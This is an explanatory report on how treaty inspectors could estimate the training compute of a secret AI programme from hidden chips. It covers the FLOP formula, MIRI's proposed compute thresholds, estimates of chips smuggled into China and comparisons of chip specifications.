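# From Hidden AI Chips to Training Compute: How the Estimate Is Made and Where It Goes Wrong

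## Chips, operations and the basic calculation

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that goes into making an AI model. Several proposed international agreements would cap it, and a state that signed one could try to evade the cap with undeclared AI chips. Inspectors who suspect this will rarely see the training itself. At best they will know roughly how many chips there are, and they must estimate the training compute from that number. The estimate is the product of six factors, most of them uncertain.

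### What training is, and why people count it in operations

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very long list of numbers that developers call parameters or weights. A computer combines these numbers with an input, such as a passage of text, to produce an output, such as a guess at the next word. Training sets the numbers. The computer runs an example through the network, measures the error in the output, works out how to change each parameter slightly to reduce that error, makes the changes and goes on to the next example. To train a large language model, the computer repeats these steps over trillions of words. Developers call this long first stage pre-training. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning, is further training that adapts the model to particular uses.

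Nearly all of this work consists of additions and multiplications, so it can be counted. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues calculate the total as two operations per connection in the network, times three, times the number of examples, times the number of passes through them. The factor of three arises because working out the corrections takes about twice as much computation as running the example through. By this rule, a network with 100 billion connections that reads 1.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) once takes about 10^24 FLOP, a one followed by 24 zeros.

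Researchers use this count as a measure of size because models that get more compute perform better and can do more, as Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, notes in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. The count is also useful to people drafting an agreement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that wants a halt to the development of superhuman AI, would rather limit dangerous capabilities directly. But it points out that nobody can know a model's capabilities until after training, when it may be too late, whereas developers can work out the FLOP before a run starts.

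FLOP is still only a rough proxy for danger. MIRI admits that nobody knows how many FLOP a dangerous system would take. It also cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three every year, and believes the recent trend is faster. A FLOP figure for a hidden project therefore measures the scale of the training, but what the resulting model could do also depends on the methods and data used.

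FLOP is often confused with FLOP/s, floating-point operations *per second*. FLOP/s measures the speed of a chip or a group of chips, while FLOP measures the total operations in a training run. The two are related like kilometres per hour and kilometres, so a slow machine can reach any total if it runs for long enough. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU*, a comparison of eight proposals for AI agreements, that a compute threshold can take either form. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) uses both, with limits of 10^27 FLOP on training a model and 10^20 FLOP/s on running it afterwards.

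### Chips, servers and clusters

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for the matrix arithmetic that neural networks need. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second (989 TFLOP/s, or 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second) in 16-bit arithmetic. The peak is higher with fewer bits per number. Analysts express a mixed collection of chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would have the same total peak speed.

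A server is the box that holds the chips, commonly eight H100s with fast links between them. A cluster is a set of servers on a network fast enough for them to work on the same job. No single chip could train a large model in reasonable time, so many chips share a training run, and they have to keep exchanging results. Two servers of eight make a cluster of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), that is about what a well-funded university lab has. The largest data centres hold more than 100,000 H100e.

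Agreements mention chips as well as FLOP because outsiders can observe the machines but not the operations they perform. Software is easy to copy and hard to track, but AI chips come through a very narrow supply chain. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also favour following chips over searching for secret data centres. Such sites may be hard to find, and improvements in distributed training will let many small sites act as one.

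Scher and Thiergart also describe how an inspection connects chips to FLOP. A data centre keeps a register of its chips' activity, inspectors check the register, and the operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. Hidden chips have no register, so all their chip-hours are unexplained, and inspectors can only calculate the most FLOP those hours could have produced.

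### The limits in MIRI's proposal

The most detailed set of limits, and the one that serves as the yardstick from here on, comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. All four authors work at MIRI. Their draft would have the United States and China lead a coalition with these rules:

| What the rule covers | Limit | Consequence |
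| --- | --- | --- |
| Any training run | above 10^24 FLOP | prohibited |
| Post-training, including further training of models older than the agreement | above 10^23 FLOP | prohibited |
| Any training run | above 10^22 FLOP | advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors on site, monitoring |
| A group of AI chips in one place or on one fast network | above 16 H100e | registration within 120 days, and a move to a monitored facility |

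Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent as 989 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. They count FLOP as either the 16-bit equivalent or the unadjusted number of operations in the run's own format, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot lower the count by switching to 8-bit numbers.

This is a proposal from a research institute and not law anywhere. It presents its numbers as a best guess, which the coalition's technical body could change. The training limits have not changed so far. In April 2026 MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced one addition to the definition of a cluster, a cap of 1,280 GB on its total memory. MIRI's summary of May 2026 repeats the three FLOP limits and the 16 H100e, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the proposal under the same title in a conference volume that July. Governments have not agreed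 to anything close to this proposal. The White House accord that President Trump and the heads of six companies signed in September 2026 does not legally compel the signatories to do anything, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* complained.

Laws that refer to training compute set higher thresholds, with milder consequences. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, though its developer can contest this (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The thresholds in other treaty proposals range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). MIRI's ceiling would rule out many models that already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that the open model DeepSeek-R1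 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and that 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by the middle of 2025.

### The formula

One way to estimate the compute of a training run is to count operations from the design of the network and the amount of data, as in the rule above. The other is to start from the hardware. The European Commission (2025) includes a hardware-based method in its guidelines for developers who must estimate their own models' compute. An inspector who has never seen the hidden model, and may not know whether it exists, can use only a hardware-based method.

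The basic version, from Sevilla and colleagues, multiplies training time, number of processors, peak speed and utilization. Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the training really gets out of the chips. Epoch AI illustrates it with iGPT-L, an image model from 2020 whose developer had reported about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, an older chip with a 16-bit peak of 125 TFLOP/s. With an assumed utilization of 0.3 and 86,400 seconds in a day, that makes

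2,500 × 125 × 10^12 × 0.3 × 86,400 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

Even here, with the chip-days on record, Epoch AI had to assume the number format and the utilization. For a hidden project the chip-days are unknown as well, and two more things can reduce the result: the owner may have to spread the chips over several sites, which wastes some of their work, and may want some of them for other jobs. So the full formula has six factors:

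**training compute = chips running × peak speed × utilization × (1 − loss from splitting) × time × share given to the run**

or, in symbols, C = N × P × U × (1 − L) × T × S. With P in FLOP/s and T in seconds the answer comes out in FLOP; U, L and S are fractions between 0 and 1.

| Symbol | Factor | Where its value comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N | chips running | "How many chips a secret programme might have running"; "Chip failures, from interrupted runs to a shrinking stock" for the decline over the years |
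| P | peak speed of one chip | "What one chip can do" |
| U | utilization | "How much of the peak speed training uses"; "Chip failures" for the time lost to interruptions |
| L | loss from splitting the run across sites | "Training across separate sites with little communication" for the method, "How much compute is lost by splitting a run" for the number |
| T | length of the run | "The longest training run worth doing"; "How the risk of discovery limits a run" |
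| S | share of compute that reaches one model | "How much of the compute goes into one training run" |

"A complete estimate and the errors that distort it" then multiplies them together.

Because the factors are multiplied, doubling the number of chips, the running time or the utilization doubles C. An error in any factor changes C in the same proportion, and six moderate errors in the same direction make a large one. If the utilization figure is an average over the whole run, including hours when chips stood idle after a fault, those chips belong in N at full number, since leaving them out would count the same loss twice. N is a single number only if the stock of chips stays constant. For a run that lasts years, the right value is the average over the run.

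### From chips to the thresholds

Two examples show how the formula works and why Scher and colleagues chose their numbers. Both use H100s in 16-bit arithmetic at 35% utilization, a mid-range value for large training runs, and assume that no compute is lost to splitting or used for other jobs (L = 0, S = 1).

Together, 100,000 H100s have a peak of 100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 = 9.89 × 10^19 FLOP/s. At 35% of that, or 3.46 × 10^19 FLOP/s, they need 10^24 ÷ (3.46 × 10^19) ≈ 28,900 seconds, or about 8 hours, to reach 10^24 FLOP.

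The proposal would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unregistered. At 35% of peak speed, 16 H100s perform 5.54 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so 10^24 FLOP would take them 1.8 × 10^8 seconds, or about 5.7 years.

| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 21 days | 5.7 years |
| 100 | 3.3 days | 11 months |
| 1,000 | 8 hours | 33 days |
| 10,000 | 48 minutes | 3.3 days |
| 100,000 | 5 minutes | 8 hours |

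Scher and colleagues estimate shorter times for the 16 chips, 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and 2 years to reach 10^24. The difference comes entirely from their assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the H100's peak speed, and 50% utilization, which they call realistic but optimistic. These assumptions tend to overestimate how fast a cheater could train, which is sensible when designing a limit.

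On either set of assumptions, the cluster limit and the ban work together. Limiting the speed of an unregistered cluster also limits the total compute it can put into a training run, as long as there is some bound on how long the run can last. Scher and colleagues say that the 16-chip limit "works well with" the FLOP thresholds for this reason. Someone with two undeclared servers can reach the monitoring threshold within weeks, which they accept, but needs years to reach the banned level. MIRI calls a run of 730 days unprecedentedly long and thinks it might be detected. Had they set the cluster limit at 160 H100e and left the ban at 10^24 FLOP, an unregistered cluster could have reached the banned level in about seven months at 35% utilization, or in 73 days on their own assumptions.

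The fit is worse for post-training. The compute limit for post-training is ten times lower, so 16 H100s reach it in the same seven months or 73 days, and someone with an old open model and two servers might well be willing to wait that long. MIRI also concedes that clusters as small as 16 H100s probably cannot be monitored reliably, so the pairing works only to the extent that inspectors can find clusters above the size limit.

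For a large hidden stock, the exact value of each factor hardly affects whether it could break the ban. If the 35% were really 20%, the 100,000 chips would need 14 hours instead of 8 to reach the ceiling. Running for a year at 35%, they would produce about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the ceiling. The six factors then determine how far the state could exceed the ceiling.

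## How many chips a secret programme might have running

Outsiders have to infer N, the number of chips a secret programme has running, from sales records, court cases and market reports. Their estimates are ranges, and the high end is often five or ten times the low end. The best-documented example is the smuggling of AI chips into China, which has led to indictments, newspaper investigations and several attempts to model the total. Hiding chips from treaty inspectors is a different problem, but anyone estimating how many are hidden faces similar gaps in the evidence.

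### Smuggled chips, counted from both ends

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that a median of 660,000 H100e of compute had reached China in breach of these rules by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute at that date and roughly a third of China's.

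The institute estimated the number of smuggled chips twice. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain (diversion) and then reach a buyer in China (resale). The evidence about these two steps comes mostly from different places, so a count of missing chips can serve as a check on a count of chips on sale.

The researchers compiled the public allegations of chip diversion from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly nine tenths of that total. In one, US prosecutors have charged Supermicro employees over servers worth $2.5 billion, but explicitly allege only that $510 million worth reached China. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported 50,000 more chips than Nvidia counted at its sites. Nobody has proved where those chips went, and the model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

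Epoch AI then lowers the total to allow for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, assuming the reports are about 80% accurate. It also scales the result up for undetected smuggling by dividing it by a detection rate, the fraction of diverted compute that has come to light. The median for this rate is 25%, with a 90% range of 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips. The figure draws on other offences, with detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. Epoch AI thinks the rate for chips should be higher than for some other illicit trades, because an investigator who catches a repeat offender often uncovers the earlier deals too. That is a reasonable argument, but it is an analogy, and the result is very sensitive to it. The diversion model has a median of 530,000 H100e. Working backwards from that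 and the 25% rate, roughly 130,000 H100e of the alleged total must survive the other discounts. Medians do not divide exactly, so this is only a rough reconstruction, but it shows how much depends on the rate:

| Assumed detection rate | Implied total |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.3 million H100e |
| 25% | 520,000 H100e |
| 60% | 220,000 H100e |
| 80% | 160,000 H100e |

The diversion model's 90% interval runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million H100e, a ninefold spread. The detection rate alone varies eightfold, so better evidence about individual cases would narrow the estimate only a little unless it also showed how much smuggling goes undetected.

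The resale model multiplies the number of vendors in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Newspapers counted 70 to 100 sellers in the summer of 2024, and the model uses 38 to 150 for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025. Sales per vendor are far less certain, ranging from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI then adds chips that buyers obtain without a vendor, which it thinks make up about a fifth of the total. The resulting estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

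Both models are Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and works out the total, building up a distribution. The researchers combined them by averaging their draws, with more weight on the diversion model. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure, because averaging two distributions with long right tails pushes the median up. Averaging also narrows the interval, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and its lower end of 290,000 is above the lower end of either model. The narrowing would be fully justified only if the two models had independent errors, but some of the same cases appear in both models. A cautious range would probably be the outer limits of the two, 180,000 to 2.3 million.

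### How far other estimates agree

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has sharply raised its estimates of chip smuggling. CNAS (2023) simulated a concerted smuggling effort and got anything from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips a year. It gave a 50% chance that such an effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Less than two years later, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) put the median for 2024 at 140,000, about eleven times as many, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Most of the new evidence came from journalists. Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though they warn that the data are patchy and probably unreliable.

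ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* extends the count to the end of 2025 and estimates 452,000 H100e, with a 90% range from 193,500 to 1.345 million. The total is the 140,000 chips for 2024 plus 312,000 for 2025, the median of the paper's own simulation. Before the Supermicro charges became public, the same simulation gave 240,000 for 2025, so a single court case raised the median by 30%.

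| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 chips | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| ChinaTalk | to the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 193,500 to 1.345 million |
| Epoch AI | to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Part of the gap between the two cumulative totals comes from how they convert chips to H100e. Both use 8-bit speed, whereas MIRI's limits use 16-bit. ChinaTalk counts every chip smuggled in 2024 as one H100, but in the think tank's model about a third of those chips were A100s, which are older and have less than a third of the H100's speed. Epoch AI therefore converts the same 2024 estimate to 103,000 H100e, and using that figure would lower ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes a larger share of Nvidia's newer B200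 and B300 chips than ChinaTalk does, and a B200 is worth about 2.5 H100s. Counted as physical chips, the two totals are closer, at 466,000 and 378,000.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the estimates share inputs. ChinaTalk starts from Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI's resale model uses the same work's vendor numbers for 2024 and typical sales per vendor. If that work misjudged how much a typical vendor sells, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

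Another approach avoids such assumptions by counting only what appears in documents. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, did this in September. It found 56 restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026, and 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. At $25,000 per chip, the price in one of Epoch AI's cases, the shipments come to about 540 chips, or about a thousandth of the modelled totals. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. The documents show that restricted chips keep arriving, but the count is too low to help choose between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

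### Chips a state could hold back from a treaty

None of these totals is an estimate of N. The smuggled chips went to many buyers, some of whom ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and the evidence does not show that the Chinese state has gathered them into one programme. A state preparing to break a treaty can also hold back hardware that is already legally in the country. By ChinaTalk's count, China had about 1.8 million H100e on its territory. Chinese companies had produced about half of that (904,000), and the rest was split almost evenly between legal imports and smuggling.

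Treaty inspectors, however, would have powers that export-control officials lack. The US Bureau of Industry and Security has six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, according to Grunewald and Fist, and reportedly faces legal limits on investigating inside China. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement under which domestic authorities would collect several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors, and international inspectors could spot-check the records and visit suspect sites. They expect that even classified government programmes will have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. The 25% detection rate for smuggling is therefore a poor guide to how many hidden chips such inspectors would find.

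Public information accounts for most of the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. (The unit may be H100e rather than physical chips, since ChinaTalk gives the same world total of 20 million in H100e.) Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. This is a loose upper limit on how many chips could be hidden, since an owner whom researchers cannot name from public sources may not be hiding anything.

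The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has estimated how much compute China could secretly divert under a treaty. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, the United States and China move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can audit. The group assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States carries out its side competently. Its 80% interval for what China could divert without the United States getting unambiguous evidence is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute. The median is 1.5 million H100e, before adjusting for the chance that inspectors later discover the secret project. The scenario uses a figure of about 500,000 H100e. The group says its members had different intuitions about this part and remain substantially uncertain.

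These counts are high because the scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world by the start of 2029, ten times the 20 million that researchers count today. As shares, the median is 0.75% and the scenario's own figure 0.25%. For a treaty signed earlier, it makes more sense to carry over the shares than the number of chips:

| Share of world compute held back | Out of 20 million H100e | Out of 200 million H100e |
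| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% (low end of the interval) | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.25% (the scenario) | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.75% (median) | 150,000 | 1.5 million |
| 1.4% (high end of the interval) | 280,000 | 2.8 million |

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed to the plan, gives a different figure. In it, the two governments can trace at least 98.5% of existing chips, which leaves at most 1.5% hidden. That is about the top of the project's interval, so it works better as a cautious planning assumption than as a best guess. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that a state could declare. That figure describes where chips are now. The remaining 1% includes small clusters that nobody is trying to hide, and a state might also fail to declare some large sites.

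Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling is 3% of world compute, more than twice the 1.4% at the top of the Plan A interval. Both estimates can be right, because Plan A assumes competent tracking in the run-up to the deal, and many owners of smuggled chips are probably firms with no part in a secret programme. But the interval depends heavily on that tracking, and its upper end would be too low if a treaty came into force with smuggling still at the level Epoch AI describes.

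The 100,000 H100s in the earlier worked example are 0.5% of 20 million. That share lies between the scenario's share and the median, so 100,000 is a fair central case for a treaty signed soon. The plausible range is about 20,000 to 300,000 chips if the tracking works, and it extends past a million if the tracking fails badly.

### Chips acquired, installed and running

All these figures count chips that somebody has acquired, but the formula requires the number that are running. To run, a chip must be in a working server with a network connection and electricity. Some chips are sold loose. In the marketplace listings that Grunewald and Fist collected, those for complete servers offered about 1,200 chips on average and those for separate cards about 400. An owner of 100,000 loose H100s would need 12,500 eight-chip servers and network equipment to connect them. Many of the chips in the largest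 alleged cases left the supply chain already built into servers, so for them the gap between chips acquired and chips running may be small.

ChinaTalk also questions whether large clusters of smuggled chips could be kept running, because Nvidia would not service them and it is unclear how well other engineers could repair them. ChinaTalk's totals also include chips that have since burned out, which matters more for older stock. It does not estimate either loss. An inspector who wants an upper limit can assume that every chip works, as long as the result is labelled as an upper limit.

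Electricity gives a firmer limit. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Colossus, the cluster that the AI company xAI built in Memphis, had 200,000 AI chips and needed about 300 MW. That is

300,000 kW ÷ 200,000 chips = 1.5 kW per chip.

Nvidia rates an H100 at up to 0.7 kW on its own. Including the other parts of the server, the network and the cooling brings this to 1.5 kW, so 100,000 H100s need about 150 MW. If one programme held all 660,000 H100e in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, it would need close to 1,000 MW, more than three times as much as Colossus.

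The number of running chips is then whichever is smaller, the number installed or the number the power supply can support:

**N = the smaller of (chips installed) and (available power ÷ power per chip)**

Suppose a programme has acquired 100,000 H100s but has only 10,000 servers, and its sites can draw 90 MW:

| Stage | H100s | What limits the number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acquired | 100,000 | supply |
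| Installed | 80,000 | 10,000 servers with eight chips each |
| Running | 60,000 | 90 MW at 1.5 kW per chip |

An inspector who put 100,000 chips into the formula would overestimate the training compute by two thirds. More chips or servers would not help this programme until it found more power. The limit is the power available at the sites it uses, however much electricity the country generates.

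The power per chip is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with about 10,000 H100e, or about 1 kW each. At that figure, the same 90 MW could run 90,000 chips, so the supply of servers would become the limit and N would be 80,000. The Colossus figure is the better guide for H100s because it comes from a real site and includes all the power the site needs. The 1 kW figure is more cautious for an inspector because it allows for more running chips.

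Newer chips also do more work for the same electricity. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement in performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year, or roughly 2.6 times over two years. A secret programme benefits from this only if it has newer chips. With 150 MW it could run 100,000 H100s, or about 250,000 H100e if its chips were two years newer. To estimate a site's compute from its power supply, an inspector therefore also needs to know which generation of chips is inside.

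## What one chip can do

An inspector who knows how many chips a programme is running still needs P, the peak speed of each chip. P rose about thirteenfold in 16-bit arithmetic from Nvidia's 2020 A100 to its Rubin chip, which is now in full production.

Chip makers calculate peak speed by multiplying the number of arithmetic units on the chip by the operations each unit completes per clock cycle and by the number of cycles per second. For the A100, Nvidia uses the boost clock, the fastest rate at which the chip runs when power and temperature allow. A chip would reach its peak only if every unit had numbers ready in every cycle, so real training always falls short.

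### Number formats

A chip has a different peak speed for each number format. A floating-point number is stored like scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and the rest for the exponent, which sets the size. Using fewer bits makes the number less precise, but the chip can multiply it with less circuitry and move it faster. The A100 can perform up to 19.5 trillion operations per second on ordinary 32-bit numbers and 312 trillion on 16-bit ones. Most of that increase comes from special units for matrix arithmetic. The speed doubles to 624 trillion with 8-bit numbers and doubles again with 4-bit numbers.

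The A100's 8-bit and 4-bit figures, however, are for whole numbers (the INT8 and INT4 formats). An INT8 number can take only 256 evenly spaced values. That is often enough to run a finished model, but the corrections calculated during training differ in size by many orders of magnitude, and evenly spaced values would round the small ones to zero. Training in 8 bits therefore normally uses a floating-point format such as FP8, which the H100 supports but the A100 does not.

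Chips with the same name can also differ in speed. Nvidia sells the H100 in a version for dedicated AI servers (SXM), with the usual 989 TFLOP/s in 16-bit, and as a plug-in card (PCIe) with about 757. The loose cards in Chinese marketplace listings may well be the slower version, in which case counting them as full H100s would overstate their speed by about 30%.

### Sparse figures, dies and packages

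Data sheets can mislead in two ways, each of which can double an estimate. The first is sparsity. Nvidia's chips can skip multiplications by zero, and if half of the values are zeros in a regular pattern, the chip does the same job in half the time. Nvidia often advertises this doubled speed, although large training runs generally use dense arithmetic, in which nothing is skipped. The H100's data sheet gives 1,979 TFLOP/s for 16-bit and 3,958 for 8-bit, with a footnote that both are half as high without sparsity. The figure 1,979 is easy to misread because it is both the H100's sparse 16-bit speed and its dense 8-bit speed. For Rubin, Nvidia lists 50,000 TFLOP/s (sparse) for running models in 4-bit and 35,000 (dense) for training in 4-bit.

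The word "chip" can also mislead, because it can mean either a die (a single piece of silicon) or a package (the finished device, with one or more dies and their memory). Epoch AI notes that Nvidia announced its Rubin rack as the NVL144, counting dies, and later renamed the same hardware NVL72, counting packages. The data sheet lists speeds per package.

The distinction between dies and chips matters more for Huawei, because some of the best evidence about its supply concerns dies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. An Ascend 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two, so 2.9 million dies would make at most 1.45 million 910Cs. The number of finished chips was lower still, because Huawei lacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory that sit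 beside the processor. The same analysts forecast 805,000 Ascend chips of all types for 2025.

### The main chips compared

The table gives dense speeds per package, in TFLOP/s. The A100 figures come from Nvidia's data sheet. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists speeds for Blackwell (the B200's generation), the 910B and Google's TPU v6e. The Ascend 950 figures are Huawei's own, and those for the 960 and 970 come from its roadmap, as reported in Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*.

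| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit floating point | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | none | 80 | 2.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H800 | 989 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296 | 96 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 1,979 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250–2,500 | 4,500–5,000 | 192 | 8.0 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 288 | 19.2 |
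| Huawei Ascend 910B | 320 | none | 64 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 780 | none | 128 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | – | 1,000 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | – | 1,000 | 144 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 960 (planned for 2027) | – | 2,000 | 288 | 9.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 970 (planned for 2028) | – | 4,000 | 288 | 14.4 |
| Google TPU v6e | 918 | 1,836 | 32 | 1.6 |

Huawei quotes 8-bit and 4-bit speeds for the newer Ascends, so the table has no 16-bit figure for them. The table gives a range for the B200 because Rahman lists 2,250 TFLOP/s, while ChinaTalk puts the chip at about 2.5 H100s, which would be nearly 2,500 TFLOP/s. Specifications can change between launch and production. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware reported a memory bandwidth of 22 TB/s for Rubin, but Nvidia now lists 19.2 TB/s.

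### Two definitions of the H100-equivalent

A chip's value in H100e depends on which of the H100's peak speeds an analyst divides by. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk divide dense 8-bit speeds by 1,979 TFLOP/s. MIRI's proposed agreement uses the H100's 16-bit speed, which puts its limit of 16 H100e at about 15,800 TFLOP/s (Rahman, who also works at MIRI, rounds it to 15,840).

For the A100 the two definitions happen to agree. One of the smuggling cases that Epoch AI counted involved 400 A100s, which it converted to 126 H100e, or 0.315 each:

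- in 8-bit, 624 ÷ 1,979 = 0.315
- in 16-bit, 312 ÷ 989 = 0.315

The 8-bit calculation uses the A100's integer speed, 624, which is of little use for training. If the H100s train in FP8 and the A100s have to stay in 16-bit, one A100 equals 312 ÷ 1,979 = 0.158 of an H100, and the 400 chips equal 63 H100s instead of 126. MIRI's rule counts every 8-bit operation in full, so the A100s would produce half as many FLOP towards the limit as 126 actual H100s training in FP8.

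The same correction applies to much of the hardware in China. The 910C has no FP8 either, and Huawei didn't introduce the format until the 950. By ChinaTalk's count, the A100s, the A800s (a version of the A100 for the Chinese market) and the two Ascend 910 models make up about 800,000 of the roughly 1.8 million H100e on Chinese territory. All of these chips count for half as much when compared with H100s training in FP8.

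A Rubin chip counts as 17,500 ÷ 1,979 = 8.8 H100e by the 8-bit definition but only 4,000 ÷ 989 = 4.0 by the 16-bit one, because Nvidia has raised its low-precision speeds much faster than its 16-bit speed. The choice of definition therefore affects how many Rubins fit under MIRI's cluster limit of 16 H100e. Three Rubins come to about 12 H100e in 16-bit, well under the limit, but in 8-bit they are about 1.7 times as fast as 16 H100s, and even two would exceed the limit. To keep the limit meaningful for new hardware, a treaty body could use whichever definition gives the higher count, as the proposal already does for the FLOP of a training run.

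### How fast is the Ascend 910C?

Published figures for the speed of the 910C, which made up most of Huawei's output in 2025, differ by about a third. Rahman's tables list 600 TFLOP/s in 16-bit. ChinaTalk counts 650,000 of the chips as 498,971 H100e, or 0.77 each, which implies about 760. *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Detailed Specs Comparison (2025‑2028 Roadmap)*, which Architects' Tech Alliance reposted, gives 800.

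Epoch AI's forecast of Huawei's 2026 production provides a check on the 910C's speed. Epoch converts the year's 1.5 million Ascends to 880,000 H100e. About 1.07 million of those chips are Ascend 950s at 0.505 H100e each, or 540,000 in total. That leaves 340,000 H100e for 430,000 910Cs, or 0.79 each. Because the 910C has no FP8, Epoch divides its 16-bit speed by the H100's 989 TFLOP/s, so 0.79 H100e is about 780 TFLOP/s.

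The figure of 600 is probably too low. The 910C joins two 910B chips in one package, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). Rahman lists the 910B at 320, so two should reach 640 unless Huawei runs them more slowly. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cites reports that the 910C achieves about 60% of an H100's performance in inference, which means running a finished model. Sixty percent of the H100's 989 is 593. Rahman's number may come from such a report, though this is a guess. If so, it describes measured inference performance, not peak speed.

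The evidence for 780 is not conclusive either. ChinaTalk took its Huawei figures from Epoch AI, so the two count as one estimate, and a reposted list is weak support. A 910C at 780 would also need dies that run faster than Rahman's 910B. Still, 780 fits the evidence best, and 600 can serve as a low case. For 100,000 chips, 780 gives 79,000 H100e and 600 gives 61,000.

### What the H100e leaves out

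The H100e measures only arithmetic. A chip also has to hold the model, fetch numbers from memory and exchange results with other chips, and it needs software to coordinate these tasks.

Memory varies widely between clusters of equal speed. During training, the chips must store the model's parameters, the corrections to them and usually some running averages. Rahman compares clusters that all come to just under 16 H100e in 16-bit. Seventeen of Google's TPU v6e chips together have 544 GB, 16 H100s have 1,280 GB, and 50 A100s have 4,000 GB. The A100s could train a much larger model without splitting it between sites. MIRI's cap of 1,280 GB per cluster would close this gap by allowing only 16 of these A100s.

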